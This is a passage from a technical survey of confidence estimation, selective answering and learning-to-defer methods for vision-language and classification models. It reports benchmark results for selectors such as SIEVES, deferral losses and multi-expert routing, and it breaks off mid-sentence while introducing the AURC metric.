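A VQA model learns to choose between possible answers to one question. To set a threshold, a developer needs scores that can also be compared across questions, which this training doesn't guarantee. For example, a model can give the same confidence score to the dose on a smudged label as to the colour of a shirt, even though it is more likely to get the dose wrong.

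One remedy is to train a selector on the first model's right and wrong answers. The selector learns only to rank answers, and checking an answer may be easier than finding one. But this requires labelled examples and running a second model, and the same blurred photo may cause both models to make mistakes.

### Reading the answering model's internal states

In VQA the approach goes back to 2022, when Whitehead and colleagues trained selectors for four models on VQA v2, a large benchmark of short-answer questions about photographs. Each selector is a small neural network that computes a confidence score from four things inside the answering model: a representation of the question, a representation of the image in light of the question, a joint representation of the two, and the model's scores for the possible answers. It never processes the photo itself. They trained it on about 86,000 questions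 outside the VQA model's own training set, because a model usually does better on questions it has already seen, which would make it look too reliable.

Because VQA v2 gives partial credit, Whitehead and colleagues trained the selector to predict how much credit an answer would earn, rather than whether it was right or wrong. A selector trained this way can learn to rank an answer worth 0.6 below one worth 1, whereas right-or-wrong training has to count the 0.6 answer as either right or wrong. Predicting credit helps most under strict risk limits. On the questions the researchers used for tuning, it gave 12.9% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 6.5% for predicting right or wrong. At a 20% risk limit, the difference was less than a percentage point.

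The table gives test results for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models.

| Risk limit | Top answer probability | Recalibrated probability | Selector | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.83% | 12.43% | 15.66% | 65.71% |
| 5% | 34.08% | 36.02% | 37.92% | 71.86% |
| 10% | 54.00% | 54.03% | 55.81% | 77.79% |
| 20% | 82.30% | 82.54% | 82.74% | 87.51% |

The selector more than doubled coverage at 1% risk and increased it for all four models at every risk limit. But at 20% risk it added less than half a percentage point, and at 1% coverage was still less than a quarter of what perfect ordering would allow. Recalibration with vector scaling also did surprisingly well. Vector scaling adjusts each possible answer's raw score separately, so unlike temperature scaling it can substantially reorder answers to different questions. At 1% risk, it achieved nearly two thirds of the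 selector's gain for CLIP-ViL but only about 15% for Pythia, the least accurate model.

The selector was trained on 86,000 extra labelled questions, so part of its advantage might have come from having more data. Whitehead and colleagues checked this by training the VQA model on those questions instead. The model's accuracy rose, but its coverage at low risk was still worse than with a selector. For a system with a strict error limit, the labels were therefore more useful for training the selector.

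They also varied what the selector could see. Coverage at 1% risk was zero with only the image and 0.02% with only the question. At 20% risk, however, the question alone allowed 76% coverage. A selector can learn which kinds of question are easier, and that is enough to meet a loose limit, just as accepting every "tumour" answer sometimes was in the brain-scan study. To meet a strict limit, the selector has to tell good answers from bad ones to the same kind of question.

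At 1% risk, the joint representation of image and question alone did slightly better (13.3%) than all four inputs together (12.9%), but it did worse at the looser risk limits. These were single runs on the tuning questions, so a difference of 0.4 points means little.

### Unfamiliar questions and closed models

A selector like this works only with the model it was built for. If the developer replaces the model, the internal representations change and the selector needs retraining. Commercial interfaces generally don't expose those representations.

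*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette et al., 2023) refined the trained selector to handle questions unlike those in its training data. This version still depends on the answering model's hidden activations (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026, *SIEVES*), so it has the same problem with closed models.

*Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan et al., 2024) introduced ReCoVERR, a method for reducing unnecessary abstention without using the model's internal states. When an answer is doubtful, ReCoVERR gathers evidence by generating further questions about the image until it has enough support for the answer or reaches its budget. For the tablets, it might generate questions about what unit follows the number or whether the box shows a second number. The system can then accept an answer that has enough support.

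Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested this approach with a newer pair of models. Pixel-Reasoner, a VLM in the seven-billion-parameter class, answered up to 100 extra questions per image, and the smaller Gemma-3-4B judged the evidence. Compared with Gemma's direct verdict on the answer, the search slightly improved AURC on one benchmark and worsened it on the other four. The effect must have been hard to measure, since coverage at 5% risk on the benchmark that improved was 13.6% in one of their comparisons and zero in another. They were also testing a competitor to their own method, using different models from the original and omitting the object detections and captions that such a search could use. Even so, the result suggests that extra questions don't help much if the model answering them is unreliable or the judge can't weigh the replies.

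### How SIEVES scores visual evidence

SIEVES, Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method, requires the answering model to zoom in on part of the image at least once before it answers, which many recent VLMs can do. The selector then judges the answer using the question, the full image, the model's written reasoning and the crops. In the tablets example, a crop of the dose would support the answer "200 mg" better than a crop of the expiry date.

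The selector is Gemma-3-4B with three small output layers, each trained on its own label to give a score between 0 and 1. The scores estimate whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image (localisation), and whether the answer fits what the crops show (coherence).

- For correctness, a program compares the answer with the reference answer. If the wording differs, a text model decides whether the two mean the same thing.
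- For localisation, the label depends on how much of the relevant region the crops contain. If the reference boxes are $B_1, \dots, B_N$ and the crops are $C_1, \dots, C_M$, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\frac{\text{area}(B_i \cap C_j)}{\text{area}(B_i)}.$$

The label is 1 if this average is at least 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so a crop that contains only 60% of the printed dose is labeled 0.

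- For coherence, another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compares the crops with the model's final reasoning and answer. The label is automatically 0 if localisation failed. Human annotators agreed with these labels on 92% of 200 examples.

The localisation measure doesn't penalise oversized crops, so a model could in principle pass by returning the whole image. Neither of the two models checked did this on V* Bench, a test of small details in large photos. Each model's median final crop covered under 5% of the image, and no final crop covered more than a quarter. The usual overlap measure from object detection would have been far too strict, because a useful crop normally includes some of the surroundings. Even with a lenient cutoff, it would have accepted only about 3% of the training examples.

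The final confidence score is a weighted sum:

$$s = 0.6\,c_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,c_{\text{local}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{coherent}}.$$

Suppose the model answers "200 mg" after zooming in on the wrong side of the box, and the three scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The combined score is 0.61. Another answer with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.84. A selector that estimated only correctness would rank the first answer higher.

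On held-out questions like those in its training data, SIEVES did no better than a selector trained only on correctness, with average coverage over seven risk limits of 26.6% against 26.7%. On five unfamiliar benchmarks, with the same answering model, it averaged 27.0% against 24.1%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's explanation is that a correctness-only selector can learn patterns specific to its training data, such as how a particular model expresses confidence, while the contents of a crop mean the same thing whichever model produced it. Most of the gain came from localisation. Adding coherence made no difference to average coverage for Pixel-Reasoner, but added 2.6 points for o3 and 1.3 for Gemini-3-Pro.

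### Transfer to o3 and Gemini-3-Pro

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector only on Pixel-Reasoner's answers, then applied it without retraining to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro, both now superseded. They had no access to either model's internal states or token probabilities, but SIEVES needs only the crops and text.

They compared it with a correctness-only selector that used the same architecture and crops, and with an untrained (zero-shot) judge. The untrained judge was an ordinary VLM that reasoned about the answer and then generated a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was correct, with the probability of "yes" as its score. Besides V* Bench, they tested on HR-Bench-8k, which has very large images; MME-RealWorld-Lite, which includes satellite images, traffic scenes and tables; VizWiz, which has photos and questions from blind people; and AdVQA, which has questions that people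 wrote to fool a model.

| Benchmark and risk limit | Answering model | Correctness-only selector | Untrained judge | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, 5% | o3 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 40.7% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | o3 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 4.5% | 1.4% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | o3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 1.2% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
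| VizWiz, 20% | o3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA, 10% | o3 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.5% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

SIEVES leads in every row, but the choice of risk limits favours it. Each row uses the strictest limit at which any method reached double-digit coverage on that benchmark, and that method was usually SIEVES. With Gemini-3-Pro, the correctness-only selector covered more questions than SIEVES on three of the five benchmarks at the next limit up. On HR-Bench-8k at 5% risk, for example, it covered 56.5% of questions, compared with 50.9% for SIEVES and 58.0% for the untrained judge. Across all three answering models and five benchmarks, however, SIEVES had higher average coverage than the correctness-only selector in 14 of 15 cases and better AURC in 13.

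The most striking result, 23.1% against zero for o3 on V* Bench, comes from only 191 questions. The researchers pooled five o3 answers to each question. When they scored the five sets separately, SIEVES averaged 22.5% and the correctness-only selector 1.9%, so the advantage is probably real. The untrained judge scored 12.1%, higher than in the pooled test, and all the figures varied widely between sets.

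Gemini-3-Pro's 95.0% on V* Bench required little filtering by SIEVES, because the model was right 94.3% of the time and its error rate was only just above the limit even without a selector. SIEVES had to remove about nine of the roughly 54 wrong answers among 955. The untrained judge nearly matched it and had a slightly better AURC (2.9 against 3.1, on a scale of 0 to 100). In the separately scored sets, the untrained judge also had higher coverage at 5% risk (91.3% against 84.4%). A developer with a very accurate answering model might reasonably try an untrained judge before collecting labels for a selector.

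On VizWiz, the benchmark closest to the case of the woman with the tablets, no method covered more than 12% of questions at a 20% error limit. Coverage was low partly because about a third of the questions have no answer in the photo, and any attempt to answer one counts as wrong. But even with o3's accuracy of 46.9% under this scoring, a judge that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one could have covered about 59% of the questions at that limit, roughly five times as many as SIEVES did.

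All of these results use the best threshold for each test set, chosen using the correct answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested thresholds set in advance on other data. SIEVES was still usually more useful than the correctness-only selector, but they say this does not show that SIEVES can control the error rate on unfamiliar data.

### Combining the judge with repeated answers

Agreement across repeated answers is the main alternative for closed models. On V* Bench, agreement across five answers gave o3 81.3% coverage at 5% risk, compared with 23.1% for SIEVES. But it gave o3 no coverage at the strict risk limits on HR-Bench-8k or MME-RealWorld-Lite. Five answers can produce only a few different scores, so if too many of the unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold can meet the limit.

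Checking whether several answers agree is also expensive. Rodriguez and Rohrbach estimate an average cost of $1.85 per 100 questions for one answer to each question and $9.83 for five, across the models and benchmarks in their cost comparison. Running the SIEVES selector on a single answer adds less than a cent per 100 questions.

The two methods can work together. The system adds up the SIEVES scores of the samples that gave each answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and divides that total by five to get its confidence. If three samples say "200 mg" with scores of 0.2 each, and two say "100 mg" with scores of 0.9 each, a majority vote picks "200 mg" with a confidence of 0.6, while the weighted version picks "100 mg" with a confidence of 0.36. In the averaged results, weighting raised coverage from 59% to 69% on V* Bench at 5% risk, and from zero to 18% on HR-Bench-8k at 1% risk.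 It added about four cents per 100 questions. But for o3 on V* Bench, plain agreement remained better.

### Comparing an answer with stored examples

A separate judge doesn't always need training. Sarkar and colleagues propose MA-PaPSP, which checks a caption against a large store of images and their descriptions. It uses an encoder such as SigLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers that are close together when the text fits the image.

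The simplest check measures how close the image is to the model's caption. Sarkar and colleagues found this unreliable because the typical distance between an image and a correct description varies by subject. MA-PaPSP makes two changes. First, it finds the stored images or descriptions closest to the new image and averages their descriptions, giving more weight to the closest ones. It compares the model's caption with this average, which estimates what a correct caption should look like. Second, it swaps the nouns in the caption to make altered versions and checks how much better the original fits. If "a girl walking a dog" fits hardly any better than "a girl walking a cat", the caption gets a low score.

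This lowered AURC from 0.136 with the simple check to 0.109 on captions of everyday photos in the MS-COCO dataset. It also helped with classifying images and choosing between similar captions. Two other scoring methods, which call large language models and cost more to run, did worse than the simple check on MS-COCO.

The results depend heavily on what the store contains. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, a general store of about 15 million images barely helped, lowering the AURC from 0.264 with the simple check to 0.252. A store of X-rays from CheXpert's training data lowered it to 0.137 with the same encoder, which was better than the 0.164 from a medical encoder with no store. A hospital with plenty of described images might therefore improve its judge without training anything. However, the test was easier than judging real radiology reports because the reference captions simply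 stated a label, such as "an image of" followed by the condition.

Sarkar and colleagues did not test the method on VQA, and it seems poorly suited to questions like the one about the tablets. The nearest stored images would probably be other medicine boxes. They could confirm that the photo shows a medicine box, but not whether the box contains 100 mg or 200 mg tablets.

### When the answering model is weak

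A trained judge that is clearly better than the model's own confidence should keep its advantage on new kinds of image. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open-weight VLMs on financial charts and documents. It compared three scores that need no training with four trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the answering model's internal states as input, much like Whitehead and colleagues' selector. The probes were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and no financial data.

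The best of the four trained probes had the highest AUROC in only eight of the 20 combinations of model and test set. P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, was best in another eight, and the other two untrained scores were best in the remaining four.

The study also compared each score with the model's ordinary answer probability, which takes no extra computation. The coverage figures below pool all five models, use a single threshold and allow a 20% error rate.

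| Test set | Average accuracy | Best score | Coverage | Gain over answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMME (charts and figures) | 41.8% | BICR, a trained probe | 9.0% | 8.7 points |
| MME-Finance, English (documents) | 44.8% | P(True) | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| FinChart-Bench (charts) | 60.8% | answer probability | 39.2% | none |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that an extra confidence method increases coverage mainly where the answering model is weak. This only partly supports using a trained judge, because the larger gain came from P(True). BICR, the best method on FinMME, couldn't accept any answers on the English documents at the same limit.

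Pooled results also hide how well a judge works for a single model. On FinChart-Bench, the easiest test set, a probe called InternalInspector had a pooled coverage of 1.0%, but it covered 94.4% of the questions for Qwen3-VL-8B alone, with a threshold set for that model. Qwen3-VL-8B was the strongest model and answered 76.5% of the questions correctly, so a perfect ordering of its answers would have covered 95.6%. For InternVL3.5-14B, which was nearly as accurate, the probe covered only 18.1%, while P(True) covered 72.7%. Developers therefore have to compare methods on the model they plan to use.

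Khanmohammadi and colleagues favour trained probes mainly because the probes' scores are better calibrated, and argue that a deferral threshold depends more on calibration than on ranking. Their results suggest that this does not hold when a developer has labelled examples on which to set the threshold. On the English documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 percentage points for BICR and 33 for P(True). Yet when at most 20% of accepted answers could be wrong, BICR could accept no answers and P(True) could accept 21%.

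BICR has one advantage specific to images. During training, it compares the answering model's internal state for the real picture with its state for a blank one, so it can learn whether the picture affected the answer. The researchers replaced the financial charts in FinMME with random images and looked at cases where the first token of the answer stayed the same. In these cases, 42% of the answers were right. BICR's average confidence in them was 0.49, compared with 0.72 for P(True) and 0.91 for another form of self-assessment. In the medical study described earlier, by contrast, only P(True) fell when the image had not determined the answer.

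### The price of labels and the risk of shared mistakes

A selector usually needs little computation. Whitehead and colleagues' network reuses what the answering model has already calculated, and the SIEVES selector takes about 0.4% as much computation to run as the answering model. Training SIEVES took less than 120 GPU-hours on high-end hardware. Requiring the answering model to zoom in may be a larger burden, since it can add steps to the answer, and it can also change the answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that 17% of Pixel-Reasoner's responses would have ended before the first crop if the system had allowed it. In about 16% of the early endings they could compare, the early answer differed from the final one.

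Labels can cost more, although automatic labelling has made them cheaper. Whitehead and colleagues used an existing benchmark with ten human answers to every question. SIEVES used about 20,000 question-answer pairs from existing datasets and also required the relevant part of each image to be marked. Using Gemini-3-Flash to mark these regions in the natural photos cost about $21 and reduced average coverage on unfamiliar benchmarks only from 27.0% to 26.3%. For a new application, someone still has to supply correct answers, and in medicine that may require specialists.

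Mistakes that the judge and the answering model share are harder to quantify. Whitehead and colleagues' selector depends entirely on the answering model's representation of the photo. If that representation doesn't distinguish a 1 from a 2 on the label, the selector can't recover the difference. SIEVES at least processes the image again with a different model, but neither model can read a number hidden by glare.

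In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's results for o3 on V* Bench, SIEVES accepted wrong answers with a good crop slightly more often than correct answers with a bad one. At a 5% error limit, it accepted 15% of the former and 12% of the latter, compared with 27% of correct answers with a good crop. A model that zooms in on the dose and misreads it can therefore look more trustworthy than one that answers correctly after zooming in elsewhere. These figures are rough because they involve only about 11 accepted errors. For Pixel-Reasoner, the model whose answers were used to train the selector, SIEVES accepted only 1.5% of wrong answers with a good crop, so its ability to catch misreadings may not transfer to other models as well as its ability to check the crop's location.

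Stored examples can also share the captioning model's mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues used BLIP-2 to write the descriptions in their general store, and their main captioning results match those they report for BLIP-2 captions. If BLIP-2 habitually confuses two objects, the stored descriptions may repeat the error and make a wrong caption look right. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because MA-PaPSP also lowered AURC for captions from Qwen-2.5-VL, from 0.102 to 0.066. A developer can reduce the risk by using a different model to write the stored descriptions, or by checking a sample of accepted answers against the images.

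## Comparing the model with whoever receives the question

A model's confidence and a selector's score both estimate whether an answer is right, but neither depends on who will receive the question if the system withholds the answer. Even if the answer is doubtful, there is no point in asking an expert who would do no better than the model. On this view, the system should pass a question on only if the recipient is likely to do better, and by enough to justify the handover.

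The resulting rule applies to any kind of model, but the evidence on how to learn it comes almost entirely from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and a few text models. None of the trained deferral rules described here was tested on a VLM.

### A threshold that moves with the recipient

Chow's rule weighs the model's chance of error, $1-p$, against a fixed cost of deferring. Here that cost depends on the recipient. Let $q$ be the probability that the recipient would get the question right. Let $c$ be the cost of the handover, in the same units as errors, so that $c = 0.05$ makes a handover as bad as 5 extra percentage points of error. Deferring costs $(1-q)+c$ on average, so it is cheaper than accepting when

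$$(1-q) + c < 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q - c > p.$$

The threshold therefore changes from question to question. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derived the threshold without a handover cost, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) added the cost. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the threshold for any measure of loss, so a wrong dose can count for more than a wrong colour.

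Someone has to decide how many errors a given amount of money or time is worth, and the choice can be fairly arbitrary. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) tested three expert classifiers of increasing size, with fees of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 on one image dataset and 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 on another.

Two example questions each carry a 5-point penalty for handover. One comes with a blurred image that nobody can read well, and the other with a legible image that takes specialist knowledge to interpret.

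| | Blurred image | Legible, specialised image |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right ($p$) | 40% | 70% |
| Expert is right ($q$) | 42% | 98% |
| Threshold for accepting ($q-c$) | 37% | 93% |
| Expected loss if accepted | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expected loss if deferred | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The system should keep the blurred image and defer the specialised one. A confidence threshold can't do this, even though the probabilities in the example are exactly right. Any threshold that defers only one of the two defers the blurred image, because the model is less confident about it. The total loss is then 0.93, compared with 0.67 for deferring only the specialised image and 0.90 for deferring neither.

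A threshold above 70% would defer both, for a combined loss of 0.70, which is nearly as good as deferring only the specialised image. This threshold works only while blurred images are rare. With nine blurred images for every specialised one, the combined loss is 5.74 for deferring all ten, 5.70 for accepting all ten, and 5.47 for deferring only the specialised one.

A system that keeps the blurred image can still avoid reading out an answer that is probably wrong if it can abstain or ask for a new photo. It should compare the loss from doing so with the loss from the other two options, and choose the option with the smallest loss.

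A recipient that is better on average can still be worse on some questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) documents cases in which a small VLM does better than a larger one from the same family. In one example, the smallest Qwen model correctly identified red traffic lights and a larger one didn't. When both models reasoned step by step, the small model's advantage persisted in 42% of the cases from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, but in under 8% of those from the MMMU test set, which depends more on knowledge. So a larger model may be a better recipient for questions about specialised images than for questions about what is visible in a photo.

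### Learning to defer

The system has to estimate $q$ before deciding whether to call the recipient. Learning to defer means training a rule for this decision on examples that include the recipient's answers. In this literature, "expert" means the recipient, even when it is another model.

In Mozannar and Sontag's version, each training example has an input $x$, the correct label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. A classifier $h$ predicts the label, and a rule $r$ equals 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the error rate of the whole system is

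$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

A handover cost adds $c$ whenever $r(x)=1$.

Standard training can't minimise this loss directly. It adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But this loss only counts mistakes, so it jumps when a decision flips and is otherwise constant. A small change in the weights usually flips no decisions, so there is no slope to show which direction would lower the loss.

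Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss. They give the classifier one more output, $g_\perp$, alongside its scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$ for the $K$ labels, and treat "defer" as another class:

$$L_{CE} = -\log\frac{e^{g_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{g_k}} \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{\sum_{k} e^{g_k}},$$

where $k$ runs over all $K$ labels and $\perp$. If the expert was wrong on an example, the second term vanishes, which leaves the ordinary loss for training a classifier. If the expert was right, the network also lowers its loss by raising the deferral output. After training, the system defers if that output is at least as high as every label's score.

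They prove that this substitute is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions gives the best possible decisions. At that minimum, the most likely label gets a share $p/(1+q)$ of the total probability and deferral gets $q/(1+q)$, so comparing the two shares is the same as comparing $p$ with $q$. For the specialised image the shares are 35% and 49%. For the blurred one they are 28% and 30%, so without a handover cost the system defers that image too.

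A developer could in principle calculate $p$ and $q$ from the shares and then subtract the cost, but the network can produce a deferral share above a half, which implies that the expert's accuracy exceeds 100%.

### Training the model and the rule together, or only the rule

The substitute loss trains the classifier and the deferral rule jointly. Mozannar and Sontag argue for this with an example in which the data fall into two groups and the expert is perfect on one of them. A simple classifier trained on all the data may fit neither group well. If the rule sends the expert's group to the expert, the classifier only has to fit the other group.

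They simulated this 200 times. Joint training was on average 6.4 points more accurate than a baseline that trained the classifier and a predictor of the expert's accuracy separately and then compared the two. This gain appeared only with a setting that stopped the classifier from learning from examples the expert got right. With the two other settings they tried, joint training matched the baseline.

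A test with human labels on small photographs gave a smaller gain. Mozannar and Sontag used about 50 crowdworkers' labels per image to simulate an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time and the separately trained baseline 95.1%, slightly less than the annotator alone. The joint system deferred 48% of the images and the baseline only 21%. If 5 points were deducted per handover, the baseline would score slightly higher, at 94.1 against 93.9 (calculated from their results), although neither system took such a deduction into account. The two approaches were about equally accurate on a text task, classifying offensive tweets.

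Joint training is often impractical with a VLM, because retraining a large model is expensive and a commercial provider won't allow it. The developer can instead keep the model fixed and train only the deferral rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls these approaches single-stage and two-stage learning to defer. A fixed model can't adapt to the expert's strengths, but the developer can add a rule to any model whose answers are on record.

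The rule then has fewer useful examples to learn from than the size of the training set suggests. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert and no penalty for deferring, only examples that either the model or the expert gets right, but not both, affect training. If both are right or both are wrong, deferring doesn't change the number of errors. With a penalty, those examples also affect training, because deferring them adds the penalty without reducing errors.

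### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues asked why plain confidence thresholds work so well in cascades, where a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if needed. They show that confidence gives the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if ranking questions by $p$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p - q$.

This holds if the recipient is equally accurate on every question. It also holds if harder questions reduce the recipient's accuracy less than the model's, roughly as one would hope with a stronger general-purpose model. It fails in the two-case example because the model's accuracy drops by 30 points from the specialised image to the blurred one, while the expert's drops by 56.

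They used pairs of image classifiers to test three conditions under which the order should no longer hold. Alongside the confidence threshold, they tested several small networks trained to estimate the recipient's advantage, or its confidence, from the first model's output probabilities. These networks don't run the recipient when deciding whether to defer.

- **A specialist recipient.** The first model knew all the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second had seen every training image of dogs but only a small share of the rest. The confidence threshold sent it non-dog images, on which it did badly. The learned rules could pick out the dogs, and gained most when the system deferred few images.
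- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave training images from 10 or 25 of 100 categories random labels. Both models were then at chance level on those categories, so deferring such images wasted the budget. The learned rules could stop deferring images on which the first model had extremely low confidence.
- **Distribution shift.** Some categories had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and a learned rule sent it more of those images.

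The blurred photo resembles the noisy-label case, since both models may be little better than guessing. Without these distortions, the learned rules did little or no better than confidence. They can't do much better if the first model's outputs don't help predict the recipient's errors, because the best estimate of $q$ is then nearly constant.

Learned rules can also overfit. When Jitkrittum and colleagues added 8% of the non-dog images to the dog specialist's training data, the specialist's advantage over the other model became harder to predict. A rule trained on which of the two models was right did well on its training data but poorly on new images, even though its network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

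Soen and colleagues repeated the comparison on small photographs and medical images. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. With a specialist recipient for skin images, the confidence threshold did extremely badly, while the rule trained on which model was right did well, though its results varied between runs. With a specialist for tissue images, the trained rule failed badly. Their own method, which compares how strongly each input favours the model or the recipient, was best or second best on most of the distorted datasets, but one version lost accuracy on the tissue images. Replacing a threshold with a learned rule may therefore only change the cases in which deferral fails.

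### Why more experts can make the system worse

With several possible recipients, the best rule defers to the one with the highest $q - c$. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding a recipient often hurts performance in practice, although in theory it never should, since the rule can ignore the new recipient.

The study covers jointly trained systems, in which the usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds one deferral output per expert. PiCCE is the study's proposed fix. The table shows system error rates averaged over three runs.

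| Dataset | Experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 4 | 42.74% | 42.10% |
| | 20 | 48.00% | 41.32% |
| MiceBone, real annotators | 2 | 15.17% | 15.23% |
| | 8 | 16.72% | 13.35% |
| Chaoyang, real annotators | 2 | 1.32% | 1.22% |
| | 8 | 3.35% | 2.04% |

A different standard loss did even worse on ImageNet, where its error rate rose from 46% with four experts to 67% with 20. On MiceBone, errors rose even though the share of images that the classifier kept fell from 61% to 44%, so the systems weren't simply deferring too little.

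This happens because the denominator, which is $1+q$ with a single expert, becomes $1 + q_1 + \dots + q_J$ with $J$ experts, so each additional expert shrinks every label's share. If the right label has a probability of 0.7 and its closest rival 0.2, one expert who is right 90% of the time reduces their shares to 37% and 11%. Ten such experts reduce them to 7% and 2%. The gap between the labels shrinks from 26 points to 5, which makes it harder for the classifier to learn which is right. Liu and colleagues call this underfitting. Earlier work had found a similar problem with a single expert, but only when the loss included a penalty for handing over.

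For each training example, PiCCE counts only the expert with the highest deferral output among those who got that example right. The sum in the denominator then becomes the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. This stopped the error rate from rising with more experts on ImageNet and MiceBone, but on Chaoyang the error rate still rose, though more slowly.

The damage is to the classifier, so it shouldn't occur when a developer attaches a rule to a fixed VLM. Choosing among recipients can still cause other problems, for example by overloading some experts and neglecting others. *DeferredSeg*, a system by Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) that passes individual pixels of a medical image to different experts, includes a penalty to prevent this.

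### The case for a plain threshold

One argument for a plain confidence threshold is that the rule $q - c > p$, even if correct, may be impractical. Few organisations record how accurate their reviewers are on each kind of case, and estimating $q$ from sparse records adds error that may outweigh the rule's benefit. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that theoretical work generally assumes that these records already exist or that developers can collect them without a budget limit.

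For chest X-rays, Sun, Strong and Noble (*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, 2026) found only one suitable public dataset in which real radiologists read images both with and without AI help. Different combinations of radiologists read its 324 images, which left too little data to learn each reader's strengths, so the researchers pooled the readings into a single composite expert. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the composite expert 91.9%. A learned rule for choosing between them was also right 92.0% of the time, and the researchers suspect it overfitted.

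Even with complete records, a deferral rule may have little to learn from. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) considers deferral from a small text-only model to a larger one. On only 37 of 1,218 test prompts was the larger model right and the small one wrong, while the reverse was true on 100. A perfect rule could have added 3 percentage points of accuracy, but a learned one would have had only those few prompts to learn from.

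These are good reasons not to estimate $q$ for every question, but a coarse estimate for each kind of question may be enough. Sun and colleagues also let their rule choose a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. A rule based only on which of 14 findings the question was about, with no information about the image, did as well as any other. Adding general image features to that rule lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. These results come from one small dataset with pooled readers, and the tests on two larger datasets used simulated AI assistance.

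Suppose that on 30% of cases of a given kind, either the model or the expert is right, but not both. Even 100 recorded cases of that kind then give a standard error of about 5 points for the difference between their accuracies. That is precise enough to show that the expert's 28-point advantage on specialised images exceeds the 5-point fee, but not to show that the 2-point advantage on blurred images is below it. The uncertainty about blurred images matters less because, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show, a wrong decision loses only the difference between the expert's advantage and the fee. That difference is 3 points for blurred images and 23 for specialised ones.

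A developer could therefore keep the confidence score and set a separate threshold of $q - c$ for each broad kind of question, provided the model's confidence is reasonably calibrated. If the records show no clear difference between kinds, one threshold is enough. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that requires no training and uses a small set of assessments to send ambiguous inputs to the most suitable expert. With little data, it matched or beat learned rules while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

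Any such record can go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) notes that most methods treat an expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases change it over time. Mou and Wynn's rule also uses the expert's recent results, and they report better deferral decisions in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. An organisation using this rule has to keep checking its reviewers' answers after deployment.

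## How selective systems are scored

When two confidence scores rank the same answers differently, which score is better can depend on the measure used. The ten answers in the first section had errors at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10. Suppose another confidence score puts the four errors at ranks 3, 8, 9 and 10. With a 20% risk limit, the new order covers more of the questions than the original (70% compared with 60%), but with a 10% limit it covers fewer (20% compared with 30%).

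Researchers disagree about how to compare such systems. Some reduce the whole risk-coverage curve to one number, usually AURC. Others set a risk limit and report coverage at that limit (C@R), or assign penalties to errors and abstentions and add them up. These measures can rank systems differently. With Gemini-3-Pro answering the questions in HR-Bench-8k, Rodriguez and Rohrbach's correctness-only selector had a better (lower) AURC than SIEVES, 3.5 against 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, but SIEVES covered about three times as many questions at 1% risk.

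### AURC and the objection to it

AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. If $R_k$ is the selective risk after accepting the $k$ most confident answers, then

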